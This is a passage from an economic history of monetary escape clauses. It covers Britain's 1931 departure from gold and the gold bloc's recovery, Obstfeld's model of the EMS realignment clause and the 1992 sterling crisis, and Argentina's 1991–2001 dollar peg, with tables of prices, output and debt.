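The authorities had not expected the attack. Officer finds that the pound's monthly average against the dollar stayed within the narrow range set by the cost of shipping gold until the end of August. The pound's long record evidently still gave it some credibility, even though it was overvalued and reserves were thin. But that record could not stop the run once people feared that others would sell.

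The pound fell sharply, and by 1935 it bought 59 percent as much gold as in 1929. Over 1930 and 1931, British wholesale prices had dropped by about 30 percent and industrial production by about a sixth. According to the figures in Bernanke and James, prices fell another 4 percent in 1932 and then began to rise slowly. Industrial production was flat in 1932, then grew every year and by 1935 was about 5 percent above its 1929 level.

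Exporters gained first. Lennard and Paker, in *Devaluation, Exports, and Recovery from the Great Depression*, compared British industries that exported heavily with those that did not, before and after the suspension. They estimate that leaving gold lowered unemployment in the exporting industries by 2.7 percentage points relative to the others. The comparison leaves out any benefit, such as cheaper credit, that reached both groups equally.

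Hardly anyone in Britain talked of returning to gold. People who had sold pounds because they expected the suspension to be permanent were right.

### The countries that stayed

France, Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Poland, which historians call the gold bloc, kept their gold parities after most other countries had abandoned theirs. Belgium, whose banks had been in trouble since 1931, devalued in March 1935 to protect them from further withdrawals. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland gave up their parities in September 1936, and Poland devalued the next month.

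Bernanke and James compare 14 countries that left the full gold standard in 1931 with the three in their sample that were still on it in 1936 (France, the Netherlands and Poland). The figures are approximate average yearly changes, in percent.

| Year | Wholesale prices, left in 1931 | Wholesale prices, stayed | Industrial production, left in 1931 | Industrial production, stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
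| 1930 | −13 | −12 | −5 | −4 |
| 1931 | −12 | −13 | −12 | −11 |
| 1932 | −1 | −15 | −7 | −17 |
| 1933 | 0 | −7 | +8 | +10 |
| 1934 | +2 | −4 | +13 | +2 |
| 1935 | +3 | −6 | +10 | 0 |

Countries that left gold and countries that stayed on it fared almost equally badly until 1931. Over the next four years, production rose by about 27 percent in those that had left and fell by about 5 percent in those that stayed. Prices rose slightly in the first group and fell by more than a quarter in the second. In a wider comparison that groups every country by whether it was on or off gold in a given year, production grew about seven percentage points a year faster off gold from 1932 to 1935. Spain, which never rejoined the gold standard, largely escaped the deflation.

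The comparison has weaknesses. Three countries are a small group, and the 14 include some, such as Germany, that imposed exchange controls in 1931 but never lowered their official parity. The most serious weakness is that governments chose when to leave. If those that left were about to recover anyway, leaving gold would not explain the recovery shown in the table.

### Did leaving cause the recovery?

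Eichengreen and Sachs (1984), in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s*, looked at ten European countries and compared each currency's gold value in 1935 with its industrial production, setting both at 100 in 1929. The line that best fits the data is

production = 153.9 − 0.69 × gold value

The line predicts production 15 percent below its 1929 level for a country whose currency was still at its 1929 parity, and 13 percent above for Britain, where the pound was at 59 percent of parity. It accounts for a little over half of the variation between countries. Countries that let their currencies fall further also tended to have lower real wages, more exports and larger cuts in central bank interest rates, which suggests that leaving gold could have helped in several ways.

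Eichengreen and Sachs give three reasons for thinking that devaluation led to growth rather than the reverse. Devaluation came before recovery in every case. The faster-growing countries were gaining gold, so growth can hardly have forced them off the gold standard. And governments' attitudes to gold came largely from their experience in the 1920s. The French had lived through repeated collapses of the franc between 1922 and 1926 and would not consider another devaluation until 1936. Britain and the other countries that had worked hardest to restore their pre-war parities gave them up with the least hesitation. This counts against the idea that a government's record of keeping a promise shows how firmly it will keep it next time.

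Bernanke and James rely more on the similarity of the two groups before one of them left gold. The countries that left in 1931 had done slightly worse than the gold bloc in the two years before, so they did not have a head start. The difference was only about a percentage point a year, which weakens the objection that a deeper slump gave them more room to rebound.

*The Ends of 27 Big Depressions* (Ellison, Lee and O'Rourke, 2023) is the most thorough attempt to deal with the problem. It studies the real interest rate, the rate borrowers pay minus the inflation they expect. If people expect prices to fall by 10 percent, even an interest-free loan costs 10 percent a year in real terms. No regular surveys of expected inflation existed, so the paper estimates it month by month with a forecasting model that uses 778 economic series and allows for the delay before each figure was published.

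In ten countries other than the United States, the real interest rate was on average 8.4 percentage points lower a year after they left gold. Higher expected inflation accounted for 7.8 points of the drop. Britain's rate rose slightly at first but was 8.5 points lower after a year.

Ellison and colleagues then tested in three ways whether leaving caused the fall:

- They compared seven countries that left between September and December 1931 with ten that left after March 1933. From the six months before September to the six months after December, the average real rate fell from 16.8 to 10.2 percent in the early leavers and rose from 13.1 to 14.4 percent in the others. The difference between these changes is 7.9 points.
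- For 11 European countries, they used only the part of each devaluation that they could predict from how inflation and output had changed when the country returned to gold in the 1920s. That experience should have shaped attitudes to gold without directly affecting interest rates in the 1930s. On this estimate, a 30 percent devaluation lowered the real rate by about 6 points.
- For five early leavers, they built a comparison from countries still on gold, weighted to match the leaver before its departure. Britain's was 72 percent Netherlands, 22 percent Switzerland and 6 percent Dutch East Indies. Real rates in these comparison cases stayed high for at least a year after the leavers' rates had begun to fall.

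Each of the three methods has a weakness, and the second uses very few countries, but all three give a large effect in the same direction. The evidence on production is weaker. Only seven countries had suitable monthly figures, and Canada's industrial production was still falling a year after it left the gold standard. The model also does not show directly what people believed. An index of American expectations based on newspaper articles recovers soon after mid-1930, while in the model people expect deflation well into 1933.

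If the model is broadly right, the loss of trust in the suspension clause helped these economies. If people had expected a return to the old parity, they would also have expected prices to fall again, as they had after Waterloo and the American Civil War, and real interest rates could not have fallen so far.

Germany, Hungary, Bulgaria and Lithuania imposed exchange controls but kept their official parities, and Ellison and colleagues find no consistent turn in expectations when they did so. Mitchener and Wandschneider (2014), in *Capital Controls and Recovery from the Financial Crisis of the 1930s*, conclude that controls slowed the loss of gold for a year but did not speed recovery compared with leaving gold and floating. Leaving gold was not enough by itself. Central banks that left early were slow to expand the money supply, which barely changed in 1932 in Britain and the countries that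 tied their currencies to sterling.

Leaving the gold standard usually did countries much less harm than its defenders had feared, and staying on it longer did damage, because the parity had become a cause of the slump. Foreign central banks that still held pounds, however, lost money when sterling fell. Not every broken commitment will remove a source of harm as this one did.

### The cost to other countries

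Leaving gold could hurt or help a country's neighbours. Bouscasse (2022) explains that buyers switch to the devaluing country's cheaper goods, but easier money there may raise demand elsewhere. Eichengreen and Sachs used gold flows to judge which effect was stronger. In their model, a devaluation can help other countries only if the devaluing country then loses gold to them. The countries that devalued in the 1930s gained gold, so the two conclude that these countries recovered partly at their neighbours' expense.

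Countries left the gold standard in a disorderly sequence, which added to the damage. Each departure led investors to ask which currency would fall next. Central banks sold foreign currencies that might lose value and tried to hold more gold, so the world's gold supported less money. Estonia had a general bank run after the sterling crisis. In the United States, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in October 1931, after Britain left, to defend the dollar. That was also the worst month of a wave of bank failures that closed 1,860 American banks between August 1931 and January 1932. The wave had begun before Britain left, so sterling's fall can explain only part of it.

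Countries still on gold also restricted trade more than countries that had left. Eichengreen and Irwin (2009), in *The Slide to Protectionism in the Great Depression*, find that these countries relied more heavily on tariffs, import quotas and exchange controls because they could not make imports more expensive by letting their currencies fall.

If sterling's fall raised real interest rates in countries still on gold, the estimate by Ellison and colleagues may be too high, because their comparison counts some of that harm as a benefit of leaving. They expect effects on other countries to make the estimate too low, but that holds only if leaving helped those countries. The possible error is limited because rates rose by only 1.3 points in the later leavers and fell by 6.6 points in the early leavers.

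Eichengreen and Sachs argue that if all countries had devalued together and issued more money against their revalued gold, they could all have gained. Without a joint devaluation, a country hurt when others left gold could still recover by leaving too. Candia and Pedemonte (2021) found that American cities dependent on exports suffered when Britain left gold in 1931 and gained when the United States left in April 1933.

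## Europe's adjustable pegs and the crisis of 1992

The disorderly devaluations of the 1930s left European governments wary of letting exchange rates move freely. After the Second World War they pegged their currencies to the dollar under the Bretton Woods system, which let a country change its pegged rate. That system collapsed in the early 1970s. In 1979 a group of European countries set up the European Monetary System (EMS), which fixed their exchange rates against one another but included an escape clause that let them change the rates by agreement. For eight years they used the clause often, without a major crisis. Then they stopped using it, and in September 1992 speculators drove Britain and Italy out of the system.

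### How the system worked

Each currency in the EMS's Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) had a central rate against each of the others, and central banks had to keep the market rate within a band around it. The band was 2.25 percent on either side for most members and 6 percent for some, including Britain when it joined in October 1990. The German mark was the strongest currency, so in practice the other central banks had to adjust their interest rates to those of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank.

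A government that could not hold its rate could ask for a realignment, a change in the central rates, but every other member had to agree to the change and its size. *The Unstable EMS* (Eichengreen and Wyplosz, 1993) lists eleven realignments between September 1979 and January 1987. In March 1983, for example, the mark rose 5.5 percent and the French franc fell 2.5 percent.

Governments had time to negotiate these changes because many of them restricted the movement of money abroad. Italy's higher inflation made an eventual fall in the lira predictable, but Italians could not freely move their savings into marks beforehand. The size of a devaluation also mattered. *Competitiveness, Realignment, and Speculation* (Obstfeld, 1988) studied a government that automatically devalues whenever prices rise. In this model, speculation alone can start a spiral of falling exchange rates and rising prices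 if the devaluation makes up for all past inflation, but not if it makes up for only part.

The founding agreement promised weak currencies unlimited support from the other central banks. German officials worried that this would encourage lax policies abroad and cause inflation at home. According to *Imported or Home Grown?* (Eichengreen and Naef, 2020), the German finance minister and the Bundesbank's president therefore exchanged letters affirming an escape clause for Germany, under which the Bundesbank could stop buying a weak currency if the country concerned did not adjust its policies.

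### Rules with an exit at a price

Economists developed a theory of such clauses while the EMS was operating. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, start from the fact that nobody fully understands how the economy works or knows which shocks will hit it. A government cannot write a rule for an event it has hardly ever seen, and waiting to learn the right response is harmful. Flood and Isard recommend a simple rule that outsiders can check, combined with discretion for unusual events.

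Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model adds a penalty for using the discretion. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, and it incurs the penalty if it dismisses the banker. In ordinary times dismissal is not worth the penalty, so the banker keeps inflation low. After an extreme shock it would be, so the banker avoids dismissal by giving the government the looser policy it wants.

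The penalty for using the escape clause matters because the clause is itself time inconsistent. A government allowed to depart from its rule only after large shocks will want to depart from it after small ones too. Under the gold standard, the clause covered events such as wars, which everyone could see. In the EMS, a government judged for itself whether its troubles were bad enough to ask for a devaluation, and the political embarrassment of asking was supposed to discourage it from doing so after small shocks.

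### How expected devaluation feeds on itself

In the 1991 working paper that introduced his model (published in revised form in 1997), Obstfeld asks whether such a penalty works. He assumes that the policymaker faces a fixed private penalty, c, for devaluing, such as lost votes or a cut in salary. The penalty has to fall on the policymaker alone, because a fixed loss to the whole country would not by itself lead the policymaker to follow the best clause.

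The rest of the model is the one that produced the inflation bias of discretion, with expected inflation πᵉ, a built-in employment shortfall k and a shock u. If the government holds the exchange rate, inflation is zero and the loss is α(πᵉ + k + u)². If it devalues by the amount that suits it best, the loss falls to (1 − λ)α(πᵉ + k + u)². The difference is

gain from devaluing = λα(πᵉ + k + u)²

The government devalues if this gain is at least c, which happens when the shock reaches the trigger

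u* = h − k − πᵉ, where h = √(c/λα)

A higher private cost raises h, so the government keeps the peg through larger shocks. Each extra percentage point of expected devaluation lowers the trigger by one point, because wages have already risen by that much and will reduce employment if the currency is not devalued.

People's expectations depend in turn on the trigger. If p is the probability of a shock at or above it, and m is the average size of such shocks, then

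πᵉ = λp(k + m)/(1 − λp)

Both equations must hold at once, and more than one pair of values may satisfy them. Suppose that λ is 0.9, k is 1.5 percent, the private cost is such that h is 3.42 percent, and shocks range from −3 to 3 percent, with small ones more likely than large ones. If people expect the currency to lose 0.48 percent per period on average, the trigger is 3.42 − 1.5 − 0.48, or 1.44 percent. Shocks at least that large occur in 13.5 percent of periods, and the government then devalues by about 3.6 percent on average. The average loss across all periods is therefore 0.48 percent, as people expected.

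If they expect 1.75 percent instead, the trigger falls to 0.17 percent. The government now devalues in 44.6 percent of periods, by about 3.9 percent on average, so the average across all periods is 1.75 percent. People are right again, although the economy, the government's preferences and the cost of devaluing have not changed.

Even in periods when the government holds the rate, the second outcome is worse than the first, because wages are 1.27 percent higher and employment is lower. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy. There had been no real devaluation of the lira since early 1987, but Italian unemployment was 12.0 percent in 1989, against a European Community average of 9.6. Italian three-month treasury bills paid 12.7 percent, while German banks lent to one another for three months at 7.1 percent. He acknowledged that Italy's large public debt may also have made investors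 doubt the lira.

### Four examples

Obstfeld works through four examples with the same range of shocks. In each, he sets the private cost at the level that would produce the best possible trigger if people expected that trigger.

| λ | k (%) | Clause, best outcome | Clause, other outcomes | Fixed rate | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.256 | none | 0.414 | 0.323 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.365 | 1.504 | 2.162 | 4.895 |
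| 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.902 | 2.653 | 2.162 | 10.66 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.867 | 2.402 or 3.291 | 1.000 | 3.359 |

The figures are losses in the same unit as before, so lower is better. A loss of 0.256 means shocks would have to be 25.6 percent larger for the ideal policymaker to do equally badly. Obstfeld does not give the discretion figure for λ = 0.9 and k = 1.5, but it follows from his formula.

With a mild distortion and λ = 0.5, the clause beats both alternatives and has only one outcome. Raising λ to 0.9 adds a second outcome, which is still better than a fixed rate. When k doubles as well, the clause gives 1.902 if people expect few devaluations and 2.653 if they expect many, and a fixed rate gives a value between the two.

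Obstfeld found the last row surprising. The policymaker there is less willing to accept inflation than in the row above, but the clause can do far more harm relative to a fixed rate. People may expect devaluation of 0.39 percent, about 3 percent, or 4.4 percent per period. If they expect 4.4 percent, they think the peg is very unlikely to hold, and they set wages so high that the government nearly always devalues. The result is almost as bad as discretion, under which inflation would be 4.5 percent.

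The equations allow another bad outcome that Obstfeld does not count. With λ = 0.9 and k = 1.5 percent, inflation under discretion is 13.5 percent per period. If people expect that much under the clause, πᵉ + k + u is still 12 percent after the most favourable shock, far above the 3.42 percent threshold for devaluing. The government then devalues every time, and the loss is the same as under discretion. The same can happen with k = 0.75 percent, so in both cases the clause is riskier than it appears in the table.

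An escape clause can therefore beat a fixed rule, but it can also do worse than one if people expect the government to use it. A government that fears the bad outcome can set the penalty for devaluing so high that it never devalues, and accept the losses of a fixed rate. More elaborate penalties might do better, but designing them would take more detailed knowledge of the economy than anyone has.

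These illustrations use assumed numbers, so they do not show how often bad outcomes occur in practice. The assumptions are not far-fetched, though, since the λ of 0.75 in the last row is close to the 0.74 that Obstfeld calculated for a dedicated inflation fighter.

### A clause that governments stopped using

After January 1987, the members of the ERM stopped realigning their currencies. The only change in the next five years was a technical adjustment in 1990, when Italy moved the lira to the narrow band. Governments took confidence from a 1987 agreement among the central banks to lend one another more, and for longer. The same agreement recommended small and more frequent realignments, but governments ignored that advice.

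They also removed the capital controls that had made realignments manageable. The Single European Act, which created a common market in goods, labour and finance, required most members to end them by July 1990. After that, a government that even mentioned devaluing risked immediate capital flight.

German reunification in 1990 was the kind of event for which the members had written the clause. It was exceptional, visible to everyone, and not caused by the weaker-currency countries. The German government borrowed heavily to rebuild the east and support incomes there. To contain the resulting inflation, the Bundesbank raised its discount rate, at which it lent to banks, from 6 percent at the end of 1989 to 8.75 percent in July 1992. Other members had to keep their rates high or money would leave for Germany. The Bundesbank argued that the members could realign without undermining confidence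 in the system, but other governments did not want to devalue against the mark.

Governments had a further reason to hold their pegs. Under the Maastricht Treaty, signed in February 1992, a country could join the planned single currency only if it kept its exchange rate within the normal band for two years without "severe tensions". As long as monetary union looked likely, governments could expect painful policies to help them qualify. On 2 June Danish voters rejected the treaty. France announced its own referendum for 20 September, and the polls were close.

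### Sterling, September 1992

Britain had joined the ERM mainly to bring down inflation. Naef (2022), in *Britain's Last Currency Crisis*, stresses that the government had little desire for closer European integration. By 1992 the country was in recession and needed lower interest rates, but it could not cut them within the ERM while German rates stayed high. Raising rates would be especially unpopular because British mortgages had variable rates and the Conservative government had made home ownership a central promise.

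The falling dollar added to the strain. US interest rates were low, and investors who left the dollar mostly bought marks, which pushed the mark up against the other European currencies. The dollar lost nearly 20 percent against the mark between July 1991 and September 1992.

In early September the Bank of England borrowed $14.5 billion in foreign currency to defend the pound. Finland, which had pegged its currency without belonging to the Exchange Rate Mechanism, abandoned the peg on 8 September. On 12 September the Bundesbank invoked its right to stop supporting the lira, which shocked the governor of the Bank of Italy. Italy devalued by 7 percent the next day, and Britain refused to devalue with it.

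On the evening of 15 September, news agencies reported an interview with Helmut Schlesinger, the Bundesbank's president. He had said that a wider realignment would have worked better and that he could not rule out further pressure on currencies. By the time the London market opened on Wednesday the 16th, the pound had fallen below its ERM floor.

The Bank of England spent more than £1 billion buying pounds before 9 a.m. It normally announced interest rate changes at 9.45, but the government hesitated, and the Bank did not announce the increase from 10 to 12 percent until 11. The selling continued, and at 2.15 p.m. the government announced that the rate would rise to 15 percent the next day. This reduced the selling but did not raise the pound above its floor. The Bank had advised the government to leave the ERM, but ministers spent the day seeking a temporary suspension of the whole system.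 France opposed a suspension because its referendum was four days away.

At 4 p.m. the Bank told other central banks that Britain was leaving, and Norman Lamont, the finance minister, announced it that evening. The increase to 15 percent never took effect. According to MoneyWeek's *16 September 1992*, the rate was back at 10 percent the next day.

Eichengreen and Wyplosz cite reports that the Bank of England spent as much as $20 billion on 16 September, half of its foreign reserves. The Bank's archives, which opened later, show that it spent more than $22 billion. Much of this money was not lost, because the Bank received pounds in exchange. Central Banking's *Cost of UK's fight to stay in ERM* gives the Treasury's best estimate of the cost as £3.3 billion, based on what the reserves would later have been worth without the intervention.

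Higher interest rates could do little once traders expected a devaluation within days, because even 15 percent a year is only about 0.3 percent a week. Sweden, which had also pegged its currency from outside the ERM, raised interest rates into triple digits and spent about $57 billion, but still had to abandon its peg in November. Its banks were already in trouble, and the high rates hurt them further.

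### After the exit

Pressure on the pound vanished as soon as it floated. The government soon replaced its exchange-rate target with an inflation target and, according to Eichengreen and Wyplosz, halved the discount rate. The pound fell, and UnHerd, a British news and opinion site, credits this with helping to end the recession and starting a period of above-average growth that lasted until 2008. The timing fits, and countries that left gold in 1931 also recovered sooner than those that stayed. But interest rates fell and the policy framework changed at the same time, and other causes must have contributed to growth that lasted so long.

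Italy also left the ERM on the evening of 16 September, saying its reserves were inadequate, and Spain devalued by 5 percent. Portugal and Spain both devalued in November, Spain for the second time, and Ireland devalued by 10 percent in January 1993.

### Did the attack cause the break?

Economists disagree about whether speculators forced Britain out of a peg that could have lasted or only hastened an exit that was coming anyway. Schlesinger took the second view. According to OMFIF's *Six lessons from Black Wednesday for today's central bankers* (2022), the Queen asked him a month after the crisis whether speculators could really be so strong, and he replied that they could, in a system of fixed exchange rates with large differences in inflation.

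That explanation fits Italy better than Britain. Eichengreen and Wyplosz find that Italy's labour costs had risen by about 20 percent relative to other countries' since 1988. Britain's relative costs had also risen, but mostly before it joined the ERM, and they were falling by 1992. Until the days before the lira's devaluation, traders were agreeing to exchange pounds for marks a year ahead at rates inside the ERM band, whereas their rates for the lira had been below its band since the start of the year. But these forward rates reflect an average forecast, so they can hide a small chance of a large fall.

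Eichengreen and Wyplosz also wrote to 560 currency trading desks in February 1993 and received 132 replies. Only 22 percent of the traders said they had expected changes in ERM rates before the Danish vote, and another 47 percent began to expect them just after it. Sixty-eight percent called high German interest rates a very important cause, and 15 percent said the same of British inflation. Asked why central banks gave up, 65 percent gave great weight to the fear that higher interest rates would damage the domestic economy. The traders were looking back after five months, and three-quarters of the desks did not reply. Still, those who answered described the same choice that the government faces in Obstfeld's model.

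The two economists conclude that the Maastricht Treaty made self-fulfilling attacks possible. A country that speculators drove out of the ERM might no longer qualify for the single currency. It would then have no reason to keep interest rates high, so it would cut them and its currency would fall. Speculators who foresaw this could profit by attacking a peg that would otherwise have lasted. As evidence, the economists cite Britain, which cut interest rates sharply after leaving the ERM even though its government and finance minister had not changed.

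Britain is an awkward example, though, because it had negotiated the right to stay out of the single currency and so had less to lose by failing to qualify. Its interest rate cuts show that the government wanted easier policy than ERM membership allowed, but not that it would have stayed in the ERM indefinitely if speculators had not attacked the pound.

Naef's evidence for a sudden attack comes from a daily index that he and Eichengreen built from exchange rates, interest rates and central bank purchases. Pressure on the pound was about 1 for most of the summer, 2.5 on 15 September and nearly 50 on the 16th, the highest reading for any currency from 1986 to 1995. On the 15th, Spain, Portugal and Italy had all been under more pressure than Britain. Naef estimated that without Schlesinger's remarks, the pressure on the pound would have been substantial but far lower. He concludes that nothing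 other than the remarks would have driven Britain out at that point.

The index supports Naef's timing better than his conclusion. It registers doubts only after they have moved the exchange rate or made the central bank act, so it can miss nervousness among a currency's holders. Naef's forecast is also based on the pattern of earlier months, when nobody had mounted a full attack on the pound, so it was bound to predict something milder than what happened. George Soros, the fund manager who made about $1 billion from the pound's fall, had concluded after meeting Schlesinger on 8 September that the pound and the lira would soon fall.

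Some economists, including Krugman (1996) in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, doubted that self-fulfilling attacks were common. Krugman's earlier work described pegs that must break because the government's policies cannot sustain them. Others pointed out that multiple equilibria may depend on assuming that all traders have the same information. If each trader sees a slightly different picture of the economy, there may be only one equilibrium.

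The two explanations are closer than this debate suggests. In Obstfeld's model, the clause leads to a single outcome when the distortion is mild and the policymaker is not very accommodating, and expectations matter only when conditions are worse. *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (Obstfeld 1995) similarly treats high unemployment as the weakness that exposes a government to attack. Britain in 1992 fits this description. Recession and German interest rates had made the peg hard to maintain, and a few words from Schlesinger were enough to convince traders that the government would give it up.

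France is a cleaner test because its inflation was low and Eichengreen and Wyplosz find no sign that it had become less competitive. Speculators attacked the franc after Britain left the ERM, and the Bank of France spent $35 billion between 17 and 25 September. French voters narrowly approved the treaty, Germany gave more help than it had given Britain, and the Bank of France bought back all its reserves within 23 trading days, at a small profit. But the attack resumed in July 1993. The Bundesbank spent about 47 billion marks supporting the franc in two days, and on 2 August the members widened most of the ERM's bands to 15 percent on either side of the central rates.

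France could then have let the franc fall a long way without breaking any promise, but it kept following the mark. Obstfeld (1995), in *International Currency Experience*, found that the franc-mark exchange rate was only slightly more variable than before. The wider band had made an attack riskier, since a currency that fell within it could rise again and leave speculators with losses. If French policy had been incompatible with the old rate, the franc should have dropped well below that rate once the government no longer had to defend it.

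## Argentina's one-to-one dollar peg, 1991–2002

Argentina's Convertibility Law, which took effect in April 1991, left the government no legal way to devalue, whereas members of the European Monetary System could devalue if the others agreed. The law set a rate that became one peso to the dollar, and the rate held for almost eleven years, through a bank run in 1995 and more than three years of recession. By the time the government abandoned the peg in January 2002, Argentines owed one another so much in dollars that the peso could not fall without disrupting most of the country's financial contracts.

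### The Convertibility Law

Argentina had lived with high inflation for more than a decade, and several attempts to stop it had failed. In late 1989 it fell into hyperinflation, and in early 1991 prices were still rising by 27 percent a month. After that record, few people would have believed another promise of restraint from the central bank, so the law tied the currency to the dollar and took away most of the bank's freedom to create money.

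The central bank had to sell dollars on demand at 10,000 australes each. In January 1992 a new peso replaced every 10,000 australes. In principle the bank also had to hold foreign reserves equal to all the money it issued. The law banned contracts in domestic money whose payments rose automatically with a price index, because they carried past inflation into future prices.

*The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (IMF Independent Evaluation Office, 2004) calls the arrangement "currency-board-like". It was looser than a strict currency board because some of the reserves could be dollar bonds issued by the Argentine government. *Living and Dying with Hard Pegs* (de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler, 2003) puts the limit at a third of the total. With 15 billion pesos in issue, the central bank therefore needed only $10 billion in foreign assets. This left it room to lend pesos to troubled banks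 in exchange for government bonds.

The law also set a maximum price for the dollar but no minimum, so the peso could legally rise. Domingo Cavallo, the economy minister when the law took effect, used to insist that this was the only lawful way to leave the peg, and that the peso would one day be strong enough to float upwards.

The dollar suited Argentina's history of inflation much better than its trade. Only about 15 percent of its trade was with the United States, and exports and imports together were about 16 percent of output. A country that trades so little needs a large change in its prices relative to foreign prices to close a sizable trade gap. With the exchange rate fixed, that change had to come from lower prices and wages at home.

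### What the peg achieved

Monthly inflation fell from 27 percent in February 1991 to 2.8 percent in May. The evaluation's yearly figures show what followed, with inflation measured from December to December.

| Year | Inflation (%) | Growth in output (%) | Public debt (% of GDP) | Foreign reserves ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 84.0 | 10.5 | 34.8 | 6.2 |
| 1992 | 17.5 | 10.3 | 28.3 | 10.2 |
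| 1993 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 30.6 | 14.0 |
| 1994 | 3.9 | 5.8 | 33.7 | 14.6 |
| 1995 | 1.6 | −2.8 | 36.7 | 14.5 |
| 1996 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 39.1 | 18.3 |
| 1997 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 37.7 | 22.3 |
| 1998 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 40.9 | 24.8 |
| 1999 | −1.8 | −3.4 | 47.6 | 26.3 |
| 2000 | −0.7 | −0.8 | 50.9 | 25.1 |
| 2001 | −1.5 | −4.4 | 62.2 | 14.6 |
| 2002 | 41.0 | −10.9 | – | 10.5 |

Stable money brought savings back into the banks and foreign capital into the country. The government also sold state companies and opened the economy to trade in these years, so the peg was not the only cause of growth.

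The peg faced its first serious test in 1995. Mexico had devalued, investors feared that Argentina would be next, and depositors withdrew almost 20 percent of the money in Argentine banks within a few weeks. Just before a presidential election, the government raised value-added tax from 18 to 21 percent and cut public wages. The IMF also lent it money. Output fell that year, but the peg held and growth soon returned.

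The government then rebuilt the banking system to suit the peg. Because the central bank could do little to rescue banks, regulators made banks hold more capital and cash. Foreign banks bought into the market and owned over 70 percent of bank assets by 2000. In 1998 the World Bank ranked Argentina's bank regulation second among the emerging economies it compared, tied with Hong Kong and behind Singapore. By the end of 2000, liquid foreign assets covered about 39 percent of deposits, enough to meet withdrawals twice as large, as a share of deposits, as those of 1995.

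### Debts, deposits and contracts in dollars

Lenders never quite ruled out a devaluation of the peso, so they charged more for peso loans than for dollar loans. Borrowers therefore took dollar loans even if they earned only pesos. The risk of devaluation also led savers to prefer dollars. Most long-term deposits, nearly all of the public debt and a growing share of mortgages were in dollars. When the state sold its utilities, it let the new owners set their charges in dollars to reassure them about their income.

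Argentines kept using pesos for everyday payments, and for most of the decade well under 10 percent of the money in current accounts was in dollars. Wages and most prices were also in pesos, so a devaluation would have cut the dollar value of people's incomes but not of their dollar debts. A shopkeeper with a $100,000 mortgage owed 100,000 pesos at the official rate and would owe 340,000 at 3.4 pesos to the dollar. By contrast, a British firm that had borrowed in pounds owed no more pounds after sterling fell in 1931 or 1992.

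Borrowing in dollars saved each borrower a little interest, but together these debts made a devaluation far more destructive. De la Torre and colleagues think this danger helped sustain the peg. They compare the law to Hernán Cortés burning his ships so that his men could not turn back. In quiet times, people could see that no government would willingly bankrupt so many voters, and the extra interest on peso loans shrank to very little. In bad times, the same debts gave people more to fear, and the extra interest jumped. They suspect that dollar debts made multiple equilibria more likely, because a loss of confidence in the peg could now do enough damage to make the fear justified.

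### Why regulators could not prepare for a devaluation

An ordinary bank regulator would have discouraged dollar loans to people who earned pesos, for example by making banks hold more capital against those loans. Argentina's regulators had reason not to, because the public would have taken such a rule as a sign that officials thought the peso might fall. The finance ministry had the same problem when it borrowed at home. Peso debt would have protected the budget in a devaluation, but it cost more than dollar debt, and investors would have asked why the government was paying extra to guard against something it had declared impossible.

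One rule even wrongly favored dollar loans over peso loans. Banks had to hold more capital against loans with higher interest rates, on the reasonable theory that riskier borrowers pay higher rates. But peso loans carried higher rates because of the risk of devaluation, so the rule could make a peso loan more expensive for the bank than a dollar loan to the same customer.

Until late 1999, IMF staff accepted the Argentine authorities' view that there was no point in studying a devaluation, even as an exercise. The authorities were reluctant to measure how much the banks would lose from one. By the time the IMF staff looked closely, there was little anyone could do to reduce the damage.

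De la Torre and colleagues nevertheless identify some precautions that would not have signaled doubt about the peg. If the peso was overvalued and could not fall, wages and prices would have to fall instead, which would also leave shopkeepers and builders less able to repay their loans. Regulators could have required banks to hold more capital against all loans to businesses that sold only at home, whatever the loan's currency, and defended the rule as a precaution against deflation. They could also have limited bank lending to the government and reserved some of the banks' cash for current accounts so that payments would continue during a run. These measures would not have saved the peg, but they would have left the banks in better condition when it broke.

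The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office judged that the best time to leave the peg was probably 1996 or 1997. Capital was flowing in, and the government had just won respect for its response to the Mexican crisis. Peso interest rates were at most two percentage points above dollar rates, which showed that markets expected no large fall in the peso. An IMF briefing paper of April 1997 mentioned that a successful programme might create the conditions for an orderly exit, but nobody worked out what those conditions were. The government had little to gain by abandoning the peg, which was popular and seemed to be working, and President Carlos Menem had staked his prestige on it.

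### Recession and rising debt, 1998–2000

Several shocks hit Argentina within a few months. Russia defaulted in August 1998, and investors withdrew from emerging markets. The prices of Argentina's commodity exports fell. Brazil, its largest trading partner, let its currency drop in January 1999. Meanwhile, the dollar was rising against the euro, and the pegged peso rose with it.

A floating peso would have fallen. Under the peg, output shrank instead, and prices fell by about 4 percent over three years, which was too little to compensate. At the end of 2001, the peso's real value against the currencies of Argentina's trading partners was about 8 percent higher than at the end of 1998.

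The government could not easily borrow to get through the slump. Public debt had risen by more than the total of the yearly deficits, because courts kept ordering the state to pay old pension claims and other arrears. A pension reform in 1994 let workers move their contributions to private funds while the state went on paying existing pensioners. The reform and related payroll tax cuts were adding at least 2.7 percent of GDP to the yearly federal deficit by 2001. Spending also rose sharply before the 1999 election. Argentina missed the deficit target under its IMF programmes every year from 1994, and the IMF kept granting waivers.

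Argentina's government owed almost all of its debt in dollars, but its tax revenue came from an economy that earned mostly pesos. The debt was 51 percent of GDP in 2000, which did not look extreme, but if the dollar had cost 1.5 pesos and nothing else had changed, it would have been about 76 percent. Lenders who thought the peso was overvalued could calculate this, and they charged higher interest rates. The higher rates deepened the recession, which reduced tax revenue and raised the debt again. De la Torre and colleagues call this a currency-growth-debt trap.

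Menem had first responded to Brazil's devaluation by proposing to replace the peso with the dollar, an even harder peg. Fernando de la Rúa, who became president in December 1999 at the head of a fragile coalition, dropped the idea, but he had promised voters he would keep the one-to-one rate. His government raised taxes in January 2000 to win back investors' confidence. In March the IMF agreed to make $7.2 billion available, though the government did not expect to need it. Growth did not return. The vice-president resigned in October over a bribery scandal, and Argentina could no longer borrow abroad on acceptable terms.

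### The policy changes of 2001

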